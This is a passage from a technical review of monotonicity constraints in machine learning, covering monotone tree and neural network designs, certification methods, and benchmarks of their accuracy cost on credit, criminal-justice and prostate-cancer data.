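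A score of 1.00 also doesn't guarantee that a model obeys the required direction everywhere. If 100 random cases contain no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, and 100 sampled values can miss a narrow dip. The constrained LightGBM trees don't need this test for numerical features, because the training method rules out any tree that breaks the required direction.

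A single tree, however, is small enough to check exactly. A program can compare every pair of leaves that two borrowers differing only in debt could reach, and confirm that the borrower with more debt never gets the lower value. A tree with 30 leaves has only 435 pairs. If GPT-5 has calculated new features, as it often did in this project, the check must also account for how each one changes with debt. A tree that passes is as reliably monotone as one from LightGBM, but each new tree the language model builds needs its own check.

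## Whether neural networks can be monotone without losing needed shapes

A neural network has no leaves, so a lender can't check it by comparing them, as it would with a single tree. The usual solution is to design the network so that it satisfies the monotonicity constraints whatever its weights are. The design must also be able to fit any monotone pattern in the data, including effects that grow quickly at first and then level off.

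### Weights that cannot be negative

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the total, z, through a fixed function called an activation. The most common activation is ReLU, or max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

The oldest method for making a network monotone requires every weight to be zero or positive and every activation function to never decrease. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) traces it to 1993. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives a short proof, layer by layer, that raising an input never lowers the prediction. If debt rises, no weighted sum in the first layer falls, because no weight is negative, and no output of that layer falls, because the activation function never decreases. These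 outputs are the inputs to the next layer, so the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the prediction.

If risk should fall as income rises, the developer reverses the sign of income before it enters the network. A feature with no required direction can have weights of either sign in the first layer, but weights in later layers must still be non-negative. To keep a weight non-negative during training, the program usually adjusts an unconstrained number and uses its absolute value, square or exponential as the weight. Tan cites a credit bureau's patent on a version of this method that processes a borrower's history in order.

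### Why ReLU rules out diminishing returns

With ReLU, this recipe can produce only convex functions. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, so a rising convex curve never becomes less steep. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and applying ReLU to a convex function does too. The network is therefore convex, however many layers it has.

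Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, use the square root as an example of what such a network can't fit. At 0, 1 and 4, the square root is 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a convex function h comes within e of all three values. Since 1 is a quarter of the way from 0 to 4, convexity requires

h(1) ≤ ¾h(0) + ¼h(4).

The left side is at least 1 − e, and the right side is at most ¾e + ¼(2 + e), which is 0.5 + e. So e must be at least 0.25 for any network of this kind, however many neurons it has. The straight line 0.25 + x/2 achieves this minimum, missing each value by exactly 0.25.

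Log-odds that can't level off are a problem in credit, where a sixth missed payment tends to add less risk than the first. Converting them to probabilities flattens the curve only where risk is already very high. In the standard layout, the restriction also affects features that have no required direction. For example, the network could predict the lowest risk in middle age, but never the highest. Runje and Shankaranarayana describe another layout that avoids this by first sending those features through an unrestricted network.

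A negative weight doesn't necessarily make a network non-monotone. The function

ReLU(x) − ⅔ReLU(x − 1)

matches the square root at 0, 1 and 4. Its slope is 1 up to x = 1 and ⅓ after that, so it never falls. The recipe excludes it only because one of its weights is negative.

### Building curves from steps and lines

A network can recover the missing shapes by using an activation that levels off at both ends, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. A very steep sigmoid is almost a step from 0 to 1, and a sum of steps can approximate any rising curve. For the square root between 0 and 4, twenty upward steps of 0.1 give an error of at most 0.1. No weight has to be negative because every step goes up.

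Daniels and Velikova proved in 2010 that networks with nonnegative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function of several features, using up to one hidden layer per feature. A model with 28 features might therefore need 28 hidden layers. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are enough for any number of features if the activations are step functions.

A two-layer monotone network with threshold neurons cannot fit every monotone function. Suppose risk should be 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the numbers measure debt and missed payments, but 1 at (1, 1). These values are monotone because (1, 1) is higher on one feature and lower on the other than either (2, 0) or (0, 2). A neuron that switches on at (1, 1) must also switch on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), because twice the larger of its two weights is at least their sum. The predictions at those two points therefore add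 up to at least 1, when both should be 0. Mikulincer and Reichman's version of this example leaves out (0, 0), but the argument needs it if the output layer can add a constant.

A four-layer network may have to be enormous. Mikulincer and Reichman's construction for d features, a maximum slope of L and an error of at most ε uses

(d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d

neurons. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 800 neurons for two features and about 12 million billion for ten. Other constructions may need fewer, but the two researchers also prove that some monotone functions require exponentially many neurons when no weight is negative, although networks with negative weights can fit them efficiently. Their example comes from the theory of logic circuits, so it doesn't show that lending data contain such patterns.

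Sill's 1997 min-max networks use straight lines instead of steps. They take the largest value within each group of rising lines, then the smallest of those results. For instance, the smaller of x and x/3 + ⅔ matches the square root at 0, 1 and 4. These networks can approximate any continuous monotone function, but Runje and Shankaranarayana describe them as very difficult to train. According to Tan, a smoothed version from 2024 fixed this problem. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) adds small monotone networks between the maximum and minimum operations. Its proof that the design can fit any smooth enough monotone function doesn't use these additions, so they aren't needed to fit such functions, though they may help with training.

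Sigmoid networks are also hard to train, as Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025). A sigmoid's outputs are all positive, so with non-negative weights they can't cancel out in the next layer. If 100 inputs average 0.5 and their weights average 0.1, the total is about 5. The sigmoid's slope there is 0.007, compared with 0.25 at its steepest. Training changes each weight in proportion to a product of such slopes, so the weights in early layers barely change.

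*Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2024) uses a ReLU with a cap, which also levels off at both ends. In their tests, training time stayed almost constant as the networks grew. But when Sartor and colleagues put capped ReLUs in a plain six-layer network with non-negative weights, every gradient was zero at the start of training, so the network could not learn.

### Activations that level off on alternating sides

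Runje and Shankaranarayana keep ReLU but add its mirror image, −ReLU(−z), which is the same as min(0, z). It rises until it reaches zero and then stays flat. Some neurons in each layer use ReLU, some use the mirror image, and some use a bounded combination of the two. For positive x, the function

⅓ReLU(x) + ⅔min(0, x − 1) + ⅔

matches the square root at 0, 1 and 4 with only positive weights.

"Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks" tests monotone networks on x³ between −1 and 1, a curve that flattens and then steepens again. With ReLU alone, going from 2 to 32 neurons hardly improved the fit, while a network that mixed ReLU with other activation functions could follow both halves. The paper also proves that mixed networks can fit any continuous monotone function, but the proof uses only the bounded neurons and allows one layer per feature. It doesn't explain why networks with few layers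 and mostly unbounded neurons worked best in the paper's experiments.

Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match any finite set of monotone data if its activations never decrease and level off on alternating sides from one layer to the next. For example, the first and third layers can use ReLU, which is flat on the left, and the second can use its mirror image, which is flat on the right. To see how this works, suppose a lender ranks its past borrowers from lowest to highest risk, with no ties.

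1. In the first layer, one neuron for each pair of borrowers draws a boundary with the riskier borrower above it and the safer one below. This is always possible because the riskier borrower must be higher on at least one feature.
2. In the second layer, one neuron for each borrower combines these boundaries to mark a region that contains that borrower and nobody riskier.
3. In the third layer, one neuron for each borrower marks everything outside the regions of all safer borrowers. This leaves that borrower and everyone riskier.
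4. The output layer adds the increase in risk at each place in the ranking. If the first three borrowers have risks of 4%, 7% and 11%, the third gets 4 + 3 + 4 = 11.

The flat sides must alternate because each layer uses its flat side to cancel cases that fail a condition. A first-layer neuron outputs a positive number when a case is on the wrong side of its boundary, so the second layer has to be flat for large totals. The second layer marks its regions with negative numbers, so the third has to be flat for small totals. Applied to a fine grid of points, the construction closely fits any continuous monotone function. This proves what such networks can represent, but the construction is impractical because a thousand borrowers would need almost half a million neurons in the first layer.

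The theorem implies that four layers with non-positive weights and ordinary ReLUs can fit any continuous monotone function, while no number of ReLU layers with non-negative weights can. Each layer with non-positive weights reverses the direction of the effect, so an even number of layers preserves it. The possible shapes change because two such layers with a ReLU between them are equivalent to two layers with non-negative weights and the reflected activation −ReLU(−x) between them. For example, the function −ReLU(1 − x), which has two negative weights, rises from −1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1 and then stays flat.

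Sartor and colleagues' final design allows weights of both signs in the same layer. With activation σ, an input h contributes wσ(h) if its weight w is positive and wσ(−h) if w is negative. Both contributions rise with h, because σ(−h) falls as h rises and the negative weight reverses the fall. Ordinary training can then set the sign of each weight, which determines which side of its contribution is flat.

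### Limiting the slope

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network g whose slope in every feature stays between −λ and λ. They then add λ times each feature that should raise the prediction:

f(x) = g(x) + λ(x₁ + … + xₖ).

The slopes of f in those k features lie between 0 and 2λ, so f is monotone in them. The prediction can still rise or fall as the other features increase.

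The program limits the slopes of g by limiting the size of the weights in each layer. ReLU doesn't work well under that limit because it is flat for half of its inputs, and the rest of the network can't make up for the lost slope. With λ = 1, a ReLU network of this kind can't fit even |x|. Nolte and colleagues instead sort the values within small groups of neurons, which changes their order but preserves their slopes. They can prove that this design fits any monotone function within the slope limit when the weights are limited in one way, but they don't have a proof for the way they found easier to train.

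Kim and Lee object that the network can't learn an effect steeper than the limit allows. A developer can raise the limit, λ, but has to know that it is too low. The limit also helps by ensuring that a small measurement error changes the prediction only slightly.

Nolte and colleagues developed the method for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's particle physics laboratory that must select in real time which collisions to record. Physicists want to keep unusual events because undiscovered particles would probably look unusual. In a simplified version with two features, an ordinary network rejected some particles that had traveled unusually far before decaying. The training data included detector faults with extreme values, labeled as background. The monotone network kept long-lived particles at a nearly constant rate but detected a few percent fewer particles overall. Monotone boosted trees also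 kept long-lived particles at a nearly constant rate, but their jagged boundary could complicate later analysis. LHCb adopted the network for data collection in 2022.

### Look-up tables with ordered entries

A lattice model stores predictions at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. The smallest lattice for debt and missed payments has four points.

| | No missed payments | Many missed payments |
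|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 2% | 8% |
| High debt | 10% | 30% |

An applicant halfway along both scales gets the average, 12.5%. For an applicant at a point m between no missed payments (0) and many (1), going from low to high debt raises the prediction by

(1 − m)(10 − 2) + m(30 − 8)

percentage points. This is a weighted average of 8 and 22, so it can't be negative. Keeping neighboring entries in order therefore makes the model monotone everywhere between them as well.

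A lattice with a fine enough grid can fit any continuous monotone function, because the function's values at the grid points are already in order. But the table of those values can get too large. With 28 features and only two values for each, it would have 268 million entries. Developers therefore combine many small lattices and pass each input through a one-feature curve first, like the one for coffee-shop distances. If the model just adds the lattices' outputs, two features that never share a lattice can't interact.

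Deep lattice networks, which You and colleagues introduced in 2017, stack layers of curves and lattices. Runje and Shankaranarayana call them the most widely used method in practice, but rigid and large. On one loan dataset, their own network reached 65.3% accuracy with 177 parameters, compared with 65.1% for a deep lattice network with 29,949. Kim and Lee say that a newer hierarchical version still becomes much slower as the number of monotone features grows.

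### Penalties and the gaps between samples

The earlier test of a soft constraint penalized slopes in the wrong direction at 200 points along a single feature, and 98 of 100 networks still had violations elsewhere. With more features, the same number of points would leave much larger gaps between them.

In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) draw 1,024 new random points at each training step and argue that thousands of steps cover the possible inputs well. That is plausible for two features but not for 28. Dividing each of 28 features into a low and a high half creates 268 million combinations. Ten thousand steps would sample about 10 million points, which would miss at least 96% of the combinations.

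Violations in these gaps are easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues trained a network with such a penalty to predict whether people with criminal records would reoffend. For one person in the data, changing any one of the four constrained features alone moved the prediction in the required direction, but changing several of them together moved it the wrong way. Individual curves missed this violation because each one varies a single feature and holds the others fixed.

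Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, propose a penalty intended mainly to reduce overfitting. For each batch of training cases, the program fits a straight line through the network's predictions for a chosen feature. It sorts the cases by prediction, and at each step from one case to the next it calculates

max(0, aΔx − Δf)²,

where a is the slope of the line, Δx is the change in the feature, and Δf is the change in the prediction. The penalty is therefore positive when the prediction rises by less than the line. Neighboring cases are usually different people who differ in many features, so this is not an all-else-equal comparison.

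The formula can also penalize the wrong models. If predictions decrease in a straight line as the feature rises, the fitted line matches them and the penalty is zero. A model that correctly predicts the square roots of 0, 1 and 4 gets a penalty of about 0.15, because the fitted line has a slope of 0.46 and rises by 1.38 between 1 and 4, while the prediction rises by only 1. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that a straight reference line may bias curved relationships.

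They tested the penalty on ride-hailing trips in Chicago, using four networks and five constrained features. For each of the 20 combinations of network and feature, they report the best result from five penalty weights. The average squared error fell in 19, although their text says all 20. Choosing the best of five results would produce some apparent gains by luck, and the errors varied widely. One network's error was 14.4 without the penalty, 12.3 with a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with a weight of 0.4. Their main results also don't include how often the networks violated monotonicity.

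### Proving that a trained network is monotone

Liu and colleagues combine their penalty with an exact check. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the output's slope with respect to debt is the sum of the contributions from the active neurons. The check finds the lowest slope that any input can produce. If that slope is negative, the developer increases the penalty, retrains the network and checks again.

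The earlier function ReLU(x) − ⅔ReLU(x − 1) shows why checking monotonicity requires knowing which neurons can be on together. The first neuron contributes 1 to the slope and the second contributes −⅔. The second alone would make the slope negative, but it switches on at x = 1, when the first is already on, so the slope there is ⅓. To determine which combinations are possible, Liu and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, which gives each neuron a 0-or-1 variable and links it to the inputs through linear inequalities.

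A solver usually begins by letting each 0-or-1 variable take fractional values, which makes the problem quick to solve. For x between 0 and 4, this gives a lower bound of −0.42 on the slope, so the solver can't rule out a violation. It then has to try 0 and 1 separately, and a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Liu and colleagues consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 of these variables, although a solver can stop early if it proves that the slope can't be negative.

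One method for deeper networks divides the layers into pairs and requires each pair to be monotone. This makes checking monotonicity manageable but excludes some networks that are monotone only as a whole. XGBoost is similarly strict in requiring every tree to be monotone. Sivaraman and colleagues proposed another method in 2020 that uses a solver to find violations, adds corrected examples to the training data, and adjusts the trained model's predictions to guarantee monotonicity. But the solver has to run for every prediction, and Nolte and colleagues note that its running time increases steeply with the size of the network and the number of monotone features.

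Some other safety checks take much less computation when a network is monotone by design. If predicted risk rises with both debt and missed payments, then over any range of the two, it is lowest where both are lowest and highest where both are highest. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, extend this to functions that both rise and fall. They subtract one monotone network, Q, from another, P, so the result always lies between P(low) − Q(high) and P(high) − Q(low), where "low" and "high" mean every input is at its minimum or maximum. These networks were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones in most of their tests. They also don't guarantee that the output rises with any given input, so they suit an engineer who needs limits on a controller's output better than a lender who needs risk to rise with debt.

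### Comparing the designs

Sartor and colleagues compared their design with other monotone networks on several public data sets. Higher accuracy and lower error are better.

| Design | Reoffending, accuracy | Loan default, accuracy | Blog comments, typical error | Fuel economy, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 0.163 | 10.14 |
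| Penalty and certification (Liu and colleagues) | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.159 | not tested |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3% | 65.2% | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Mixed activations (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | 69.2% | 65.3% | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Capped ReLU (Kim and Lee) | 69.3% | 65.0% | 0.150 | 7.44 |
| Limited slope (Nolte and colleagues) | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.160 | 7.58 |
| Weights of both signs (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.149 | 7.34 |

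The newest design is first or tied for first in every column, but usually by very little. If a fifth of the 6,172 people in the reoffending data were in the test set, a lead of 0.2 percentage points would mean two or three more people classified correctly. The old design with sigmoids does nearly as well as the newer ones on the first three data sets, despite its training problems. In Runje and Shankaranarayana's earlier comparison, a network with non-negative weights reached only 67.3% on the reoffending data. Careful setup may therefore matter more here than the choice of design.

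These data sets also don't require complicated shapes. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% on the reoffending data with only 37 parameters, and 65.3% on the loan data with 69. These results are better evidence of simple patterns in the data than of a highly expressive design, which is what Nolte and colleagues take them to show.

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) puts an adjustable curve on every connection between neurons, where a person can inspect it. Each curve rises because every coefficient equals the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive. The network was 69.6% accurate on the reoffending data and 65.5% on the loan data, almost the same as the smoothed min-max network.

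Krasnov and colleagues also tested their design on artificial functions of two, four and six features. It fitted them closely, while the same kind of network without constraints failed badly on functions of four or more features. But these functions were polynomials with only positive coefficients and positive inputs, so the effect of a single feature never levels off. Sartor and colleagues used a more relevant function, x + cos x, which repeatedly flattens and steepens but never falls. Networks with non-negative weights could not fit it using ReLU and learned it slowly using sigmoids. Sartor and colleagues' own design learned it faster than either and, with larger layers, came close to matching an unconstrained network.

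## What the constraints cost in accuracy

A monotonicity constraint prevents a model from fitting a relationship that rises and then falls, however flexible the model is otherwise. Supporters of constraints expect no loss of accuracy when the required direction is true, and they hope for a gain where data are thin. Sceptics reply that many real effects change direction, and that a constraint then discards a pattern that would have improved the predictions. Either side can be right, depending on the data. A constraint removes errors caused by noise, but it adds errors wherever the true relationship violates it. More data reduces the noise but doesn't correct the errors from a false constraint. As data accumulate, a true constraint should therefore affect accuracy less and less, while a false one should reduce it more.

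### A benchmark on five sets of credit data

Koklev's benchmark, published in December 2025, covers the boosted trees that many lenders now use, which Wang and Gupta's comparisons did not. For each of three libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and five public data sets, Koklev trained one model with monotonicity constraints and one without on the same cases, then tested both on the same held-out cases.

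Each model also had its own search for the best settings, such as the number and size of its trees. The search covered 625 combinations (256 for the largest data set), and each was scored by training on two thirds of the training data and predicting the rest, three times. Searching separately is fairer to the constrained models, which may need different settings. With XGBoost, the constrained model ended up with deeper trees than the unconstrained one on four of the five data sets.

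Koklev defines the price of monotonicity as the relative loss in performance:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%.

If AUC falls from 0.800 to 0.792, the relative loss is 1%. Out of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, the constrained model puts 8 more in the wrong order. The same fall is 2.7% of the model's advantage over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, so dividing by the full AUC makes the loss look smaller.

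To measure uncertainty, Koklev drew 1,000 random samples from the test cases, with replacement, and recalculated the loss in accuracy each time. Each calculation compared both models on the same sample, so an unusually easy or hard set of borrowers affected them alike. The table gives averages over the three libraries. Its last column uses the Brier score, which measures errors in predicted probabilities, so an increase means worse predictions.

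| Data | Training cases | Features constrained | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (online loans) | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (US borrowers) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit (cardholders) | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy (companies) | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

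The 95% interval for the change in AUC excludes zero in 10 of the 15 combinations of library and data set, and in all ten the constraints lowered AUC. CatBoost did 0.5% better with constraints on German Credit, but the interval runs from a gain of 1.9% to a loss of 0.8%. German Credit has only 700 training cases, so supporters would most expect constraints to help there, but its 300 test cases are too few to tell whether they do.

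Of the five datasets, Lending Club is the closest to real use, because Koklev trained the models on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018. The constraints made almost no difference to AUC, although they might have helped by stopping the models from learning patterns that didn't last.

Koklev suggests that the number of constrained features relative to the amount of data may determine how much accuracy is lost. The figures don't support this well. German Credit has one constrained feature for every 175 training cases and Polish Bankruptcy has one for every 179, yet their average losses are 0.3% and 2.4%. The share of features constrained doesn't explain the difference between data sets either, since it is 60% for Give Me Some Credit and 64% for Polish Bankruptcy. Five data sets are too few to separate the effects of sample size, the share of features constrained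 and wrongly chosen directions, and results from three libraries on the same data are not independent evidence.

The intervals are also too narrow because they leave out the variation that would come from training the models on different borrowers. Koklev split each data set into training and test cases only once and drew the random samples from the test cases alone. Even without the variation from training, XGBoost's loss on Polish Bankruptcy could be anywhere from 0.1% to 4.4%.

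### Rankings and probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. A borrower with a predicted risk of 20% adds 0.04 by repaying and 0.64 by defaulting.

Suppose half of a bank's borrowers have a true risk of 10% and the other half 50%. A model that predicts exactly these risks has an expected Brier score of 0.17. If it predicts 20% and 40% instead, the score rises to 0.18, about 6% worse. AUC doesn't change, because the riskier group still ranks higher. A bank that uses the model only to reject its riskiest applicants would make the same decisions, but one that sets interest rates by predicted risk would charge the wrong amounts.

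*Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues, 2025) compared XGBoost models with and without monotonicity constraints on Lending Club data. The constraints moved predicted risks toward the average and lowered them more for people who defaulted than for people who repaid. The researchers attribute the constrained model's worse performance to the smaller gap between the two groups. They conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit. However, moving predictions toward the average raises the predicted risk for the safest borrowers, who could pay slightly more if the lender prices by risk.

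The Brier score reflects both calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match observed rates, and sharpness, which is how far the predictions separate safe cases from risky ones. In the example, predicting 30% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated, since 30% of borrowers default, but the score would be 0.21 because the model would no longer separate the borrowers. Koklev describes this distinction but doesn't report the two parts separately. The breakdown matters for the 12.9% rise on Polish Bankruptcy because a bank can repair poor calibration afterwards, by passing every prediction through a rising curve that leaves the required directions intact, but can't restore information the model has lost.

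Some information was probably lost, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which Koklev also reports, fell by 13.6% to 16.4%, depending on the library. This measure depends on how many of the companies ranked as riskiest really fail. AUC can fall much less when failures are rare. The test set had about 148 bankrupt companies and 3,000 healthy ones. If 60 healthy companies moved to the top of a perfect ranking, AUC would fall only from 1 to 0.98, but 60 of the top 148 companies would be false alarms.

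The percentage changes in AUC and the Brier score aren't comparable, because a small absolute change is a large percentage of a small starting value. Predicting the average rate of 4.7% for every Polish company would give a Brier score of 0.045. Any useful model scores below that, so a 12.9% rise is less than 0.006.

### Reversing the directions

To check the chosen constraint directions, Koklev trained XGBoost models with every direction reversed. In these models, for example, more late payments could never raise the predicted risk.

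| Data | Fall in AUC, intended directions | Fall in AUC, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| German Credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Average | 0.9% | 8.6% |

For Give Me Some Credit, this is convincing evidence that the six directions are right as a group. Three of the features count late payments, and a model that can't predict higher risk as those counts rise loses a fifth of its AUC. The result for German Credit is indistinguishable from zero.

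On Polish Bankruptcy, reversing 41 directions reduced accuracy only about 1.6 times as much as imposing the intended ones. The difference should have been far larger if the intended directions were mostly right and the model needed them. The model may have recovered much of the information from the 23 unconstrained features, which are financial figures from the same companies, as with Caruana's duplicated feature. Some of the true effects may also not be monotonic. If companies fail most often at both ends of a ratio's range, a constraint in either direction keeps the model from fitting part of the pattern.

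Some of the directions may also be wrong for the companies that matter most. Koklev requires risk to rise with the ratio of long-term liabilities to equity (what a company owns minus what it owes). A company with long-term liabilities of 10 million and equity of 20 million has a ratio of 0.5. If losses reduce its equity to −5 million, the ratio becomes −2. All else equal, the constraint then prevents the model from rating the company as riskier than it was before it became insolvent.

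A small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the constraint's direction is right, because the loss is also small when the model hardly uses the feature or when another feature can replace it. A large data set makes a small loss more informative, because an unconstrained model trained on 829,347 loans would have had a good chance of learning a real effect in the opposite direction. But constraining an unneeded feature doesn't reduce accuracy, however many loans there are.

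Reversing all the directions together can't show which ones are right. For the Taiwanese cardholders, Koklev required risk to rise with six records of late repayment, which few people would dispute. Koklev also required it to rise with the customer's credit limit, although lenders tend to give higher limits to customers they trust more, and with a code for marital status, despite the paper's statement that categories stay unconstrained. The repayment records alone could explain most of the 5.6% loss from reversal, so the check could succeed even if the other directions were wrong. Reversing one feature at a time would reveal more, though other features carrying similar information could still hide a mistake. Since one person chose all the directions, the benchmark measures how Koklev's constraints affect accuracy, and another lender's constraints could reduce it by more or less.

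### What limits on interactions cost

Hu, Nair and colleagues argue that in many fields a model with single-feature curves and feature pairs captures most of the structure in tabular data. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (February 2026) includes a test of this claim on 24 data sets, using five-fold cross-validation to compare an EBM without interactions, an EBM with a limited number of pairs, and unrestricted XGBoost. The table shows how widely the results differ.

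| Data | Measure | No interactions | With pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | Accuracy | 72.8% | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Reoffending | Accuracy | 68.3% | 68.4% | 66.4% |
| Customers leaving a company | Accuracy | 88.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| California house prices | Typical error | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Bicycle rentals | Typical error | 100.2 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| Noise from an airfoil | Typical error | 4.54 | 2.05 | 1.54 |

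Forbidding all interactions did not measurably reduce accuracy on the credit and reoffending data. XGBoost scored lower there, but this doesn't prove that the ban improved predictions, because XGBoost ran with the same settings on every data set and careful tuning might have closed the gap. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it depends only on which side of a cutoff each prediction falls. In Yang and colleagues' (2024) results for the Taiwanese cardholders, banning interactions lowered AUC by 0.5%. That is about half the average loss from Koklev's monotonicity constraints on data from the same lender, though the two studies used different features.

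On other data sets, banning interactions reduced accuracy substantially. Without interactions, the model made almost three times as many mistakes in predicting which customers would leave, and allowing pairwise interactions removed the whole difference. XGBoost had a lower error than the additive model on 12 of the 14 data sets with numerical outcomes, and a lower error than the model with pairwise interactions on ten of them. Adding pairwise interactions therefore often recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

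For bicycle rentals, pairwise interactions closed about three quarters of the gap in accuracy between the additive model and XGBoost. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, also on rentals, they achieved more than nine tenths of the improvement that deeper trees did. The scale may explain much of the difference, since Yang and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the number of rentals. If rain halves rentals at every hour, rain and hour interact in the number of rentals but not in its logarithm. A developer can therefore lose less accuracy to an interaction limit by choosing a suitable scale.

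A model limited to pairwise interactions loses accuracy when the effect of one feature depends on two others together. *Interpretability-by-Design* tested models on simulated data in which one feature's curve depended on the signs of two others. The additive model explained 48% of the variation in the outcome, the model with pairwise interactions explained 71%, and a third model explained 99%. The third model gives each feature several curves and uses simple conditions on other features to choose among them, so it can represent a three-way interaction without a three-dimensional chart.

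With the same method, a few well-chosen interactions can recover much of the accuracy lost to a ban. On the rental data, allowing one condition per feature gave models with about two interactions on average, such as separate curves for the hour on working days and days off, and reduced the typical error from 100.2 to 73.7. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports a more favorable result on other data sets with numerical outcomes, where an EBM with only four selected interactions had a better average rank than XGBoost. But ranks don't measure how large the differences were, and a model can rank well on average while having much larger errors on a few data sets.

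The amount of data also affects how much accuracy the constraints lose. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers covering 430 data sets and finds that neither method consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on data sets with more cases and more features, although their advantage narrowed over time. One likely reason for the advantage is that larger data sets let networks learn more of the real interactions. Banning those interactions should therefore reduce accuracy more as data accumulate, as a monotonicity constraint in the wrong direction does.

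## Where the directions come from and who is right when data disagree

The value of a monotonicity constraint depends on whether its assumed direction is correct. Developers choose the direction using specialists' advice, published guidelines or the data, and these sources can disagree. When the data contradict a specialist, the specialist may be wrong, the sample may be noisy, or the records may reflect something other than the effect the specialist has in mind, such as the treatment patients received.

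### Asking clinicians

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues used records on 85,432 American patients who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer. Their models predicted whether each patient would survive ten years, and 74.9% of the patients did.

To choose the directions, the researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect a patient's chance of survival if nothing else changed. They kept the features on which most clinicians agreed and discussed them with their main clinical collaborator. This left nine of the 23 features: age, other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look. For all nine, a higher value could never raise predicted survival.

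The survey used the right comparison, all else equal. But the first stage required only a majority of the five clinicians, so a direction could pass even if two rejected it. The four measures of stage also overlap, so it is hard to imagine one getting worse while the others stay the same.

Vallon and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 68,345 patients and tested them on the other 17,087. Without constraints, average predicted survival rose and fell erratically as tumor stage, PSA or the secondary Gleason pattern increased, even at values that many patients had. Adding the constraints removed these reversals, and AUC was 0.77 both before and after.

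They also drew 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained models did better on average with 100 or 200 patients, but there was no difference with 300 or more. This supports the argument that true directions help when data are scarce, although the benefit disappeared at a size that most medical databases exceed.

In another test, they reversed all nine directions, so that predicted survival could never fall as the cancer got worse. Performance dropped at every training size. Like Koklev's reversal test on credit data, this supports the directions as a group but not each one individually.

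### Why a model's behavior can change at no cost

Vallon and colleagues suggest that underspecification explains the equal AUCs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that test about equally well but behave differently in use. If some of those models already obey a required direction, a constraint can select among them without reducing accuracy, but if none do, it has to reduce accuracy.

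D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients. They trained 15 neural networks, using three designs with five random starting points each. On ordinary test data, the networks' scores ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6 on a measure of how well a model finds true cases without raising false alarms.

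The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart, though they should have changed little if the network relied only on the patient's physical condition. Two networks that differed only in their random starting points changed their decisions mostly for different patients. A network trained without the time of day did just as well on the original test data, so the reliance on timing was unnecessary.

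D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where a misleading pattern is in the data and the most accurate model has to use it. Their example is Caruana's work on pneumonia, in which asthma seemed protective. A constraint against such a pattern should reduce test accuracy unless other features can make up for it.

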